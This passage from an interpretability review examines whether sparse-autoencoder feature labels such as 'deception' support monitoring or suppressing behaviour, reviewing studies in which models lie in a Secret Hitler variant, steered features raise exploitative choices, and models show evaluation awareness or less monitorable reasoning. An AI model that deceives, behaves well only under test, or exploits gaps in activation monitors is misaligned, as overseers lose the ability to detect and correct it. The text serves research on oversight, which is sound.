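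Negative steering also differs from ablation, and a philosophy-of-mind feature may well be inactive while the model writes a recipe. To show that the model needs these features to write recipes, researchers would have to ablate them during that task.

### A screen of fifty features

To find out how common such changes of role are, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen generated 12,000 answers while steering 50 Qwen features at five strengths. They decided in advance to count a feature as switching if, at some strength, words typical of its normal texts became at least 30 percentage points less common while the text stayed coherent. One feature met this criterion, but its steered text consisted of repeated words separated by commas. No features met the criterion once they used a better check for broken text.

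This null result is weak evidence about how common switching is, because the rule also missed the "AI self-disclaimer" feature. The rule required the words typical of a feature's texts to become rarer, but this feature's words became more common at +500. The coherence test also favoured the wrong texts. It used the unsteered model to measure how surprising each steered text was, and rejected any that were at least twice as surprising as normal. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the comma-separated strings passed at about 1.3 times the normal level, while the contemplative voice failed at 6.8 times.

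Qwen was also a poor model for the screen because it was already repeating itself at the strengths that changed its style, which left little coherent text in which to find a new voice. Gemma and Llama kept their normal variety of words at strengths that had clear effects, but the researchers did not run the 50-feature screen on them. They give no estimate of how common such switches are.

### What it means for a neuron to have one job

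Recent work seems to show less variation in neurons. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. If most neurons have one job, the variation in SAE features may come from the SAEs, although researchers use "job" to mean different things.

Cammarata seems to be talking mostly about what a neuron responds to. One example is a neuron for the *Titanic*, which also responds, more weakly, to things like other voyages and steam engines. An automated tool listed unrelated jobs for this neuron, but it used only the preceding text and missed that the neuron often fires just before the word "boat". Firing before "boat" is closer to an effect, although a neuron can fire before a word without making the model more likely to predict it. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be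 and still count, and on how broad "one thing" can be.

Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by what they add to the output. By that standard, a neuron that adds "John" on two unrelated prompts has a single role. They likewise based their 1% figure on unrelated concepts added at once, not unrelated triggers. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers.

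This consistency arises partly because a neuron's output vector never changes, which is why Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, call it a "context-gated steering vector". An SAE feature's decoder direction is also fixed, but Hoang and colleagues still found varied effects, because later layers can respond differently to the same vector.

Shone and Dunlap read these vectors with the J-lens, which averages over that variation. It builds on a technique introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) to find concepts a model is ready to put into words. *J-space, open models*, Elie's largely AI-written account of experiments with the method, explains the measurement. The researcher slightly changes the residual stream at one layer, records how the final layer changes,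 and averages the response over many positions and prompts. This produces one fixed matrix per layer, like the matrix $J$ in the linear case. The matrix gives each vector the same reading in every text, so it can show what a neuron typically contributes but not how much that contribution varies. Shone and Dunlap's experiments with switching neurons off are a more direct check.

Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons activate a given neuron and how its output affects later neurons, then group these small circuits into what they call modes. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons have either a single mode or one with far more causal importance than the rest. For instance, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Of the neuron studies, this one comes closest to measuring a causal role, and it suggests that many neurons have one main role.

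Tigges and colleagues found that strong activations have most of the influence. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. That figure may not hold for other models. inneratom-ai found that, with the same limit on loss, Gemma 3 models had to keep 21.5% to 37.9% of their neurons on each token, so more of their weaker activations matter.

The choice of intervention can matter for neurons as well. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which discusses Cammarata's essay, reports that setting neurons to zero and replacing their values with resampled ones gave completely different results for the same neurons.

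A unit can have a clear average effect and still vary a lot between texts. Suppose that every effect has length 1 and consists of a shared part of length 0.5 and another part, perpendicular to it, that points in an unrelated direction each time. The average cosine between two effects is then

$$C = 0.5^2 = 0.25$$

Two typical effects would be about 76 degrees apart, so Hoang and colleagues' method would be unlikely to find one consistent direction. But averaging over 64 texts would shrink the unrelated parts to a length of about 0.11 and leave the shared part at 0.5, so the average would give a clear reading, such as "John". Running the same test on neurons and SAE features from one layer would show whether neurons are really more consistent than SAE features.

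### Three meanings of "the same causal role"

Saying that two features with the same label have the same causal role could mean that their effects are the same on average, are the same in each text, or follow the same rule.

A feature's average effect across texts is the easiest to measure, but it can hide opposite effects. Suppose that feature A raises the logit for "are" by 1 in each of two texts, while feature B raises it by 3 in the first and lowers it by 1 in the second. Both have an average effect of +1, but ablating A makes "are" less likely in both texts, while ablating B makes it more likely in the second. The average also understates the effect of a feature that copies words from the context, because the feature can raise a different word's logit in each text. If it raises 64 different logits by the same amount, one in each of 64 texts, the average vector of logit changes is only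 an eighth as long as the vector for each text.

Causal similarity avoids both problems by comparing effects text by text. Two copying features that are active on the same texts can have a causal similarity close to 1 even though each feature's effects vary widely from text to text. This is the most useful comparison for an engineer who plans to ablate one of two features. It doesn't work for features that are never active together, such as the algebra and novel features.

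A shared rule can cover that case. For example, one copying feature might be active only in novels and another only in computer code. They would promote different words in different texts and so fail both of the other standards, but the rule "promotes the word that followed this phrase last time" would describe both. Researchers could test the rule by measuring the logit of whichever word it picks out in each text, and checking that ablating the active feature lowers that logit in new novels and new code.

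A vague enough rule fits almost anything. "Affects the relevant word" would be true of a feature that promotes the copied word and of one that suppresses it. A useful rule must predict the sign of the effect before the test and specify the strengths at which the prediction holds. "Promotes disclaimers" is wrong for the Qwen feature at +500, but it might still be correct at the values the feature reaches on its own.

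## What an overseer can infer from a label

An overseer, the person or team responsible for noticing and preventing unwanted behaviour, rarely has time to test features text by text. It is quicker to search the labels for "deception", then watch or suppress every feature that comes up. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Labelled features could be part of that evidence, but AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood.

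### The reasoning behind a search for "deception"

The overseer's argument runs as follows:

1. The label "deception" describes each of these features correctly.
2. Features with this label act alike.
3. Together they cover the behaviour, so the model does not deceive anyone without using at least one of them.
4. Therefore, watching these features is a way of watching for deception, and suppressing them is a way of suppressing it.

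An overseer can monitor for deception using features that are active when the model deceives, even if they contribute nothing to the deception. Suppressing those features works only if they do contribute, and in the direction the label suggests. A label based on the inputs that activate a feature, however accurate, therefore supports using the feature for monitoring but not for suppression.

The label "deception" is ambiguous because the feature could be active when a text describes deception, as in a novel about a con artist, or when the model itself is about to mislead someone. Labellers mostly see text that the model did not write, so the label is probably better evidence that the feature detects the topic than that it is active when the model lies.

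### Lying in a game

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested this argument's conclusion directly in *The Secret Agenda*. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden teams, and wrote a transcript of the first five rounds and part of the sixth. The model then joins as the secret leader of the Fascists and a candidate for president. Two other players demand to know which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose the vote, but if it lies and wins the vote, its team wins the game. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them.

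All 38 models lied at least once, but this doesn't mean they all lied often. Each model had between two and 30 trials, and a model that lies 20% of the time has a 99.9% chance of lying at least once in 30. Grok 3 lied in only two of ten trials, though the paper gives rates of 90% to 100% for many of the larger models. The prompt also instructed the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so the study can't show that they would lie without encouragement, as DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge. This limitation matters less for testing labels, because the model still makes a statement that contradicts information in its prompt.

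To test whether labelled features activated on the lies, the researchers searched the feature labels of a Gemma 2 SAE for words such as "deception" and "falsehood". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the examples. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

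These results are hard to interpret. The paper gives no activation rates and no comparison with honest answers, so even the "secrecy" feature might be active throughout any game with hidden roles. It does not specify which tokens the researchers checked. The full game prompt contains the word "deception", so a feature that detects the topic should have been active somewhere in it. An appendix describes two of the supposedly inactive features as "consistently flagged", but it is unclear whether this means that the keyword search found them or that they were active.

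The researchers also steered more than 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B, chosen by hand for labels related to deception, identity, scheming and concealment. They renamed the game's teams Snails and Slugs to remove the political content. The steering scale ran from −1, which suppresses a feature completely, to +1, which amplifies it as far as possible. No single deception feature made the model tell the truth at −1, and the model lied at both −1 and +1 when they steered the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". Steering a banana feature did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least one topic.

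There were three exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but made the text barely coherent. Amplifying "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth. Amplifying "articles and linking words in formal declarations", a feature that a search for "deception" would not have found, led the model to confess in the style of a public apology.

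If suppressing the labelled features does not suppress the lie, at least one of the overseer's premises is false for this game, but the experiment does not show which. The features may detect the topic of deception and play no part in lying. Each may contribute to the lie, with other features compensating when it is suppressed alone. The lie may also depend on features with other labels, such as following instructions or playing a role, or on information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. DeLeeuw and colleagues noticed that steering sometimes changed the form of the lie, and suggest that the features may influence how the model deceives, not whether it does.

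The researchers had more success with insider trading. They gave Llama 70B 149 prompts about a stock trader with inside information and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, identified it without making it, or refused. Plots of SAE activations separated trades from refusals. The features that differed most had labels such as "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "quantity fields in structured data". None of these labels mentions dishonesty, so an overseer searching for "deception" would have missed these features.

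These features probably do not reflect a decision to break the rules. The paper describes sorting only the 70B model's responses, but the labelled features come from the smaller Llama 8B. If the 8B model's responses were not sorted, the features may only distinguish prompts that tend to produce trades from prompts that tend to produce refusals. The paper also reports no accuracy on new prompts.

### How far a correct label reaches

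A label can be accurate for the texts its author saw and unreliable elsewhere. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which is commonly written in two alphabets. Software can convert text from one to the other without loss, so a sentence's script can change while its language, wording and meaning stay the same.

Karne took 300 sentences about news, travel and general knowledge, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added a paraphrase of each, which native speakers checked. Karne then found features of Gemma-3-27B that were active at the last token of both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described content. If such a label is right, the feature should also be active on the other versions of the sentence, and the table shows how often it was not.

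| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed an average of 30.1% of the Serbian sentences, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. They missed sentences in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as those in Latin script (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). For example, a layer-40 feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on three versions of a sentence about a Polish skier but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version.

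The measured gap between languages is probably an overestimate, because Karne chose the features using English and Russian, which favored those languages. The comparison between the two scripts avoids this problem. Both comparisons look only at the last token, so a feature counted as a miss may have been active earlier in the sentence, where a monitor could have detected it. Karne also notes that a more general feature may take over when a specific one is inactive. Karne did not test labels such as "deception" and mentions them only as hypothetical examples.

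Better labelling would not necessarily have helped. Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same results, and a manual check found that the labels mostly fitted the texts on which the features were most active. The features were narrower than the concept, in ways that roughly match how common each language is online. English is the main language of 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian of 6% to 7%, and Serbian of less than 0.3%. Karne suggests that labellers could use texts in several languages, or mark features that respond inconsistently to the same content. An overseer who saw the label "Olympic athletes" would then also see a list of the languages in which someone had tested it.

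### What suppressing "deception" means

Even when labelled features clearly change a model's behaviour, an overseer may not be able to infer from the labels what the change means. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own act of focusing, then asked it to answer honestly whether it was subjectively conscious. In each trial, they randomly chose two to four features with labels about deception or role play and either suppressed or amplified them together. The model said it was conscious in 96% of the 50 trials with suppression and 16% of the 50 with amplification.

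If the claims of consciousness were role play, we would expect the opposite result. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences. In support, they steered the same features while the model answered TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to attract common misconceptions. Average truthfulness was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and it was higher with suppression in 28 of 29 categories. This suggests that the features affect more than talk about consciousness. However, comparing only the two kinds of steering does not show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it less truthful.

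Suppressing the features may instead weaken the effect of training models to deny being conscious. Berg and colleagues doubt this, because the same steering made little difference to violent, sexual and other content that training discourages. It also produced no claims of experience after other prompts, such as one to write about the Roman Empire. These results suggest that suppression doesn't loosen trained restrictions in general. But it could still weaken denials of consciousness specifically, if training linked those denials to these features and refusals of violent content to others.

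The model might also be imitating how people write about their inner lives without representing this as role play. In that case, suppressing role-play features would not remove the claims. Berg and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot rule this out.

All of these interpretations depend on inferring the features' effects from their labels. One of the features is labeled "the assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". It could help the model take on new characters or stay in the character it already has. The assistant is itself a trained character that habitually denies being conscious. If the feature keeps the model in that character, amplifying it should produce more denials, and it did. The denials would then be scripted, as Berg and colleagues suspect, but a scripted denial can still be true. The 96% figure is therefore good evidence that the features influence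 the model's statements about itself, but weak evidence about whether the model has experiences.

Berg and colleagues steered several features, including one labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", and a feature in the lying game has the same label. Both teams used features that the company Goodfire had released for Llama 3.3 70B, so this was probably the same feature. Suppressing it made the model more likely to say it was conscious in Berg and colleagues' study, but did not stop the model from lying about being a Slug in the game. If suppression made the model more honest, it should have helped in the game as well. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model was prompted to be honest in the consciousness study and to win ruthlessly in the game. Still, anyone who had read only the consciousness study would have had good reason to expect the feature to work as an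 honesty control.

### Exploitation, lying and the words for them

Labels such as "manipulation" and "deception" suggest behaviours that go together. *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) tested whether they do in Llama 3.3 70B. The paper studied the "dark triad" of personality traits, which consists of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Berg and Lulla first chose features by searching the labels for words such as "Machiavellian". They also had the model answer 140 questionnaire items as a manipulative character and again as a kind one, then picked the features whose activity differed most between the two sets of answers. This second method selected features labelled "manipulation and control", "disregard for societal expectations" and "acting without consequences". The two methods selected none of the same features.

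Berg and Lulla amplified three features at a time and gave the model a personality questionnaire, 12 everyday scenarios and a set of moral dilemmas. In the first two columns of the table, higher scores mean darker answers. The last two columns show how often the model endorsed a harmful act.

| Condition | Questionnaire (1–5) | Scenarios (1–5) | Harm with little benefit | Harm with large benefit |
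|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.56 | 1.38 | 20% | 20% |
| Features from the contrast, amplified | 3.31 | 2.15 | 48% | 50% |
| Features from the contrast, suppressed | 2.51 | 1.33 | 40% | 36% |
| Features from the label search, amplified | 2.96 | 1.33 | 46% | 56% |
| Prompt to act as a Machiavellian | 4.66 | 4.83 | 40% | 50% |

The features from the label search changed how the model described itself but not what it chose in the scenarios. Berg and Lulla conclude that steering features chosen by label may alter a model's self-description without altering its conduct. But in the dilemmas, the same features more than doubled the endorsement of harm. Suppressing the features from the contrast also raised it, so the dilemmas may be sensitive to almost any disturbance. The scenario results are a better guide, and they show that the labels "narcissistic", "threats" and "Machiavellian concepts"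 did not help find features that changed the model's choices.

The paper reports an effect size of 10.62 for the contrast features on the scenarios. The number is so large because it is the change divided by the variation between five nearly identical runs. The change itself was 0.77 points on a five-point scale, which is clear but moderate.

Amplifying the contrast features raised the model's score for willingness to report a colleague's error for personal advantage from 2 to 4. Its scores for letting a colleague take the blame and for hiding a car's defect from a buyer stayed at 1, the lowest possible. Its answers also did not change in a separate game where it could mislead another player about which option paid more. The paper's title refers to these unchanged results.

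That game is poor evidence, because the model gave the same answers even when the prompt told it to manipulate others. It also kept recommending the same option after the researchers swapped the payoffs, so it was probably not responding to the payoffs. The two deception scenario items are better evidence, because their scores can rise and steering did not raise them. Under the Machiavellian prompt, the 12 items averaged 4.83, for a total of 58 out of 60, so these two must have averaged at least 4.

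But two items is a small sample, and the result depends on which items count as deception. The score for letting a beneficial misunderstanding persist, which Berg and Lulla classed as exploitation, rose from 2.0 to 3.6. The score for taking credit for a team's work, which they classed as grandiosity, rose from 2 to 4. In the dilemmas, steering also made the model willing to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Many people would call all three deceptive. The experiment supports the narrower claim that these features increased some kinds of dishonesty for personal gain and left others unchanged.

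The three features also had different effects when Berg and Lulla amplified them separately, though "antisocial" would be a fair label for each. "Acting without consequences" increased aggression and callousness. "Manipulation and control" increased exploitation but not aggression or callousness. "Disregard for societal expectations" mostly strengthened harmful choices that the model already made. On the scenarios, the separate increases of 0.19, 0.34 and 0.32 add up to 0.85, slightly more than the 0.77 increase from amplifying all three together, although the paper describes the combined effect as greater than the sum of the separate ones. There is no sign that the features reinforce one another on average, but some individual choices changed only when all three were amplified.

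### Four uses of a label

How much these problems matter depends on what the overseer wants to do.

| Use | What it needs | How a shared label can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Raising an alarm | Activity that reliably accompanies the behaviour | Mixes good indicators with features that are active on harmless text |
| Explaining a decision | The actual cause of one output | Gives credit to a feature that was active but had no influence |
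| Intervening | A predictable effect, including side effects | Combines features whose effects differ or cancel out |
| Certifying absence | Coverage of every way the behaviour could arise | Makes a long list of features look complete |

An alarm has the easiest requirement, because a feature can be a good indicator without causing anything. A shared label can even help here. Suppose that each of $k$ features misses a share $m$ of deceptive conversations and is wrongly active in a share $f$ of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, an alarm that goes off when any of them is active has these error rates:

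$$\text{missed} = m^k \qquad \text{false alarms} = 1-(1-f)^k$$

With a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 1% per feature, using three features instead of one lowers the missed share to 2.7% and raises the false-alarm rate to 3.0% if their errors are independent. If all three features miss the same conversations, the missed share stays at 30%. Karne's results suggest that errors may well coincide, since the features tended to fail on the same languages. The extra false alarms are also a problem when the behaviour is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, about 6.5% of the alarms from a single feature would be correct, compared with about 3% of the alarms from three independent features.

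An overseer who already has examples of a behaviour may not need labels to detect it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, review two large comparisons. In one, classifiers trained on SAE features did no better across 113 classification tasks than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. In the other, four simpler methods outperformed an SAE at concept detection on a set of 500 concepts. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations.

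To explain a model's decision, an overseer needs to know more than that a feature with a certain label was active. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a growing need at Anthropic for investigations into why a model misbehaved, which often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Suppose two "deception" features were active just before a lie. One may have contributed to the lie while the other only responded to the topic. To find out, an investigator has to change each feature separately on that text, then both together in case one can compensate for the other.

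For an intervention, testing the effect matters more than the label. Suppressing a group of "deception" features to make Llama more truthful might improve its answers on TruthfulQA and, after some prompts, make it say it is conscious. Neither effect is obvious from the label, and features with opposing effects may cancel out. Once an engineer has measured what the whole group does in the relevant setting, it hardly matters whether each label was right.

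Certifying absence is much harder. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, as optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." A simple calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the overseer's initial probability that a model has some harmful tendency, and $r$ the probability that a search of its features would reveal the tendency if it existed. Assuming that the search never gives a false alarm, the probability after it finds nothing is

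$$P(\text{tendency} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 10% and $r$ is 99%, the probability falls to about 0.1%. If $r$ is 60%, it falls to 4.3%, and if $r$ is 10%, it falls to 9.1%. The overseer would therefore need to know $r$, which is difficult to estimate for a kind of behaviour that nobody has observed, because success on known examples may not carry over to new ones.

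Adding features with the same label raises $r$ only if they cover cases that the existing ones miss. In the lying game, watching four features about deception or misinformation would have been little better than watching one, because all four were mostly inactive. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and they say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are sufficient for the most important failures.

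### Labels as leads

Labels are more useful when an overseer does not yet know what to look for. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful then, because they provide a long list of concepts that nobody had to specify in advance. Researchers have used such lists to find which concepts predict whether people will click on a headline, and an auditor could use them to find concepts that bias a model's answers. A wrong label does limited harm here because the auditor still has to test whatever the search suggests, but a missing label is worse because it may leave the auditor with nothing to test.

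In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influenced his view of the field. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test will look safe, so its outputs alone may not reveal the problem. If researchers find a feature whose label mentions tests, they can use the label as a reason to investigate, but the evidence comes from suppressing the feature and seeing whether the model behaves worse.

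Overseers also increasingly need ways to monitor models from the inside. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more reasoning without writing it out, even an imperfect internal monitor could catch problems that readers of the output would miss.

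Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Such monitors need not depend on feature labels. Karne points to natural language autoencoders, which translate a whole activation vector into text, so an overseer would not have to choose among dozens of features with the same label. But Karne argues that these autoencoders share a weakness with feature labels, because a description can be accurate on the inputs researchers used to develop the tool and fail on others without warning.

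## Labels that tell causal roles apart

An overseer would need less of this testing if labels described what a feature does as well as what activates it. Researchers have proposed several ways to write such labels, or to detect labels that don't distinguish a feature from its neighbours.

### Describing what a feature promotes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, developed two methods for writing output-side labels, which describe what a feature makes the model more likely to say. The cheaper method, VocabProj, starts from a list of promoted tokens like the one that Neuronpedia uses. It computes the list from the output matrix $W_U$ after normalising the decoder direction:

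$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_j)$$

A language model, GPT-4o mini, receives the 50 tokens at each end of the ranking and writes a label.

Unlike VocabProj, the other method, TokenChange, also captures what the later layers do with the feature. It runs the model on 32 random texts of 32 tokens each, sets the feature to a high value, and averages the change in each token's logit. The labeller then sees the 20 tokens whose logits rose most on average and the 20 whose logits fell most.

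Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested labels in two ways. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's peak activation is higher, on average, in the sentences that should activate it. In the output test, as in the steering test in *SAEExplainer*, a judge picks which of three sets of text matches a label. Here the steered model continues open-ended prompts such as "I think", and the two wrong sets come from amplifying other features chosen at random.

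Across about 12,000 features and neurons in four models, input-side labels generally did better on the input test and output-side labels did better on the output test. For Gemma 2 2B features in the residual stream, the judge picked the right set for 49.2% of input-side labels, 56.5% of VocabProj labels and 54.9% of TokenChange labels. After correcting for lucky guesses, as in the earlier calculation for *SAEExplainer*, the judge recognised the effect for about 24% of features from an input-side label and about 35% from a VocabProj label. Even output-side labels therefore fail to describe the effects of most features.

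Combining both kinds of information worked best. On Gemma 2, the combined labels beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on both tests. For example, one feature is active mainly on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Some of the gain on the input test may come from the combined labels being longer, which gives the sentence writer more chances to include a word that activates the feature.

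The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output-side label was a broader version of the input-side one, and for another 23, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation, so an engineer could have learned almost nothing about those features' effects from an accurate input-side label.

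Output-side labels can also describe "dead" features, meaning those that were never active in the researchers' sample of text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens that such features promote or suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features tested in the residual stream, but only 9.1% of those tested in MLP layers. An overseer should therefore not assume that a feature listed as dead will stay inactive.

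The main gap is that Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish concepts that a feature promotes from concepts that it suppresses, so a feature that makes "Texas" less likely could get the same label as one that makes it more likely. Writing a separate label for each end of the token list would be an easy improvement. The output test also compares each feature with random ones, which usually have unrelated effects. Comparing the feature with others that have the same label would be a harder test and more relevant to shared labels. The label "plural nouns" would then pass only if it helped the judge tell one plural-noun feature's effect from another's.

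### Telling a feature from its neighbours

McCann proposes a similar comparison for the inputs that activate a feature. The method finds the $k$ features whose activation patterns overlap most with feature $j$, and then checks whether the label separates $j$ from each of them. For a neighbour $g$, let $t^+$ be a text that activates $j$ but not $g$, and let $t^-$ be a text that activates $g$ but not $j$. A judge $J$ reads the label $L(j)$ and estimates the probability that each text activates the feature. The discrimination score is the share of pairs in which the judge gives $t^+$ the higher probability:

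$$S_{\text{disc}}(j) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\big(J(t^+, L(j)) > J(t^-, L(j))\big)$$

Suppose two features are both labeled "plural nouns", but one is active on plural nouns in algebra and the other on plural nouns that follow a preposition. The annotators' notes in McCann's collection describe features much like these. The table shows invented probabilities from a judge scoring the algebra feature, with the algebra text's probability first.

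| Activates only the algebra feature | Activates only the preposition feature | With "plural nouns" | With "plural nouns in algebra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both polynomials have real roots" | "She walked through the gardens" | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.97, 0.03 |
| "These equations have no solutions" | "He lived among the farmers" | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.98, 0.02 |
| "The vectors are perpendicular" | "Rain fell on the tents" | 0.93, 0.95 | 0.96, 0.03 |
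| "Matrices rarely commute" | "They met near the docks" | 0.95, 0.92 | 0.95, 0.04 |

The judge gets two of the four pairs right, no better than guessing, when given the short label, and all four right when given the longer one.

McCann suggests eight neighbours and four pairs for each neighbour, and estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much work as a detection score. That estimate seems to count a detection score as a single judgement. EleutherAI asked the judge about 70 texts per feature in its detection test, and 32 pairs contain only 64 texts, so the judging might take about the same amount of work. Finding the neighbours takes additional work, because it requires comparing activation patterns across the dictionary.

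The score measures differences in activity, not in effects. The longer label separates the algebra and preposition features perfectly, but both might promote "are", and an engineer could then use either one to steer the model. The score is undefined for OpenAI's two hypothetical full-stop neurons, because no text activates only one of them. It is also undefined when one feature's inputs fall entirely within another's, which can happen after feature splitting.

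McCann's easier proposal is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This needs no new judgements, but it penalises harmless copies. Suppose the eleven San Francisco features in the largest SAE described earlier all had the label "San Francisco", a detection score of 0.9 and the same effect. Each adjusted score would be 0.9/11, or about 0.08. In the smallest SAE, which had only one San Francisco feature, the same label would keep its score of 0.9. Two features with the same label but opposite effects would each score 0.45, although they are much more likely to mislead an engineer than the eleven copies.

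It would be better to divide by the number of different effects among the features that share the label. The eleven copies would then keep their score of 0.9, while the opposing pair would still drop to 0.45. But this requires measuring the effects, and the main advantage of the simpler version is that it doesn't.

### Reading a feature from its weights

Part of a feature's role can be seen in the model's weights without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare a feature's encoder and decoder with the parts of the model they interact with. Two of the four comparisons involve attention. Each attention head gives every token a query, which influences which tokens it attends to, and a key, which influences which tokens attend to it.

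| Weights compared | What the result estimates |
|---|---|
| Encoder and input embeddings | Which input tokens activate the feature |
| Decoder direction and output matrix | Which output tokens the feature promotes or suppresses |
| Decoder direction and the next layer's query weights | How the feature changes what a token looks for |
| Decoder direction and the next layer's key weights | How the feature changes the attention a token receives |

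The output reading is essentially VocabProj. The attention readings show how a feature affects where the model attends, which lists of promoted tokens or activating texts cannot show. For example, one "plural nouns" feature might directly promote "are", while another might lead a later verb to attend to the noun.

Liu and Deng treat a feature as tied to particular tokens if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. In the output reading, about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B meet this standard. That share depends on the thresholds, but the trend across layers persisted when Liu and Deng varied them. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none of the features in the earliest layers meet the standard in the output reading, while more than half in the last layer do. The input reading shows the reverse. An output-side label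 based on weights alone would therefore be nearly useless for most early Llama features, which agrees with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' finding that VocabProj does worse in early layers.

They then checked the readings by ablation. In selected layers, they removed up to 100 token-aligned features, one at a time, and measured the change in the logit of each feature's top token. For comparison, they removed other features active at the same position with decoder directions of the same length. The token-aligned feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for token-aligned features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others. Removing features that the weights linked to attention also changed attention far more than removing the comparison features did.

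These differences are large, so the weights are a good guide to which part of the model a feature affects. They are weaker evidence about the direction of the effect, because the comparison used only the size of the change, not its sign. Each test also used the text on which the feature was most active, and that text may not be typical.

Even a clear list of promoted tokens can need careful reading. One Gemma-2-9B feature promotes "trusted" and "Trust" but also "distrust" and "mistrust". "Trust" would be a fair label for the topic, but amplifying the feature to make the model more trusting might make it more suspicious.

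### "Texas" and "Say (Texas)"

The "Texas" and "say Austin" features in Claude show why it helps to record a feature's role as well as its topic. Birardi and Paulo assign roles automatically to the features in an attribution graph. A language model writes four or five probe prompts that resemble the original, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". The method records where each feature's activation peaks in each probe, then assigns the role given by the first matching rule in a fixed list.

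| Role | Main rule | How the feature gets its name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on one token only, in at least 80% of probes | That token, such as "Texas" |
| Say-X | Peaks mainly on function words such as "is", and is in layer 7 or later | A nearby content word, as in "Say (Texas)" |
| Relationship | Is active across much of the prompt | Its strongest content word, as in "(containing) related" |
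| Concept | Fits none of the rules above, and usually peaks on content words | The word with the strongest activation |

One feature in layer 20 peaked on "is" in the original Dallas prompt. In the probes, it peaked on "is", "the" and "as", each time just before the word "capital", so the method labelled it "Say (capital)". A labeller who saw only the original prompt might have called it "is".

Birardi and Paulo compared these groups with a person's by running their swap test with Texas as the target. The model switched to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states with these groups, 38 with a person's grouping of the Texas features, and none with random features. Processing one prompt takes 14 to 24 minutes on a single L4 graphics processor, while an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read a graph by hand.

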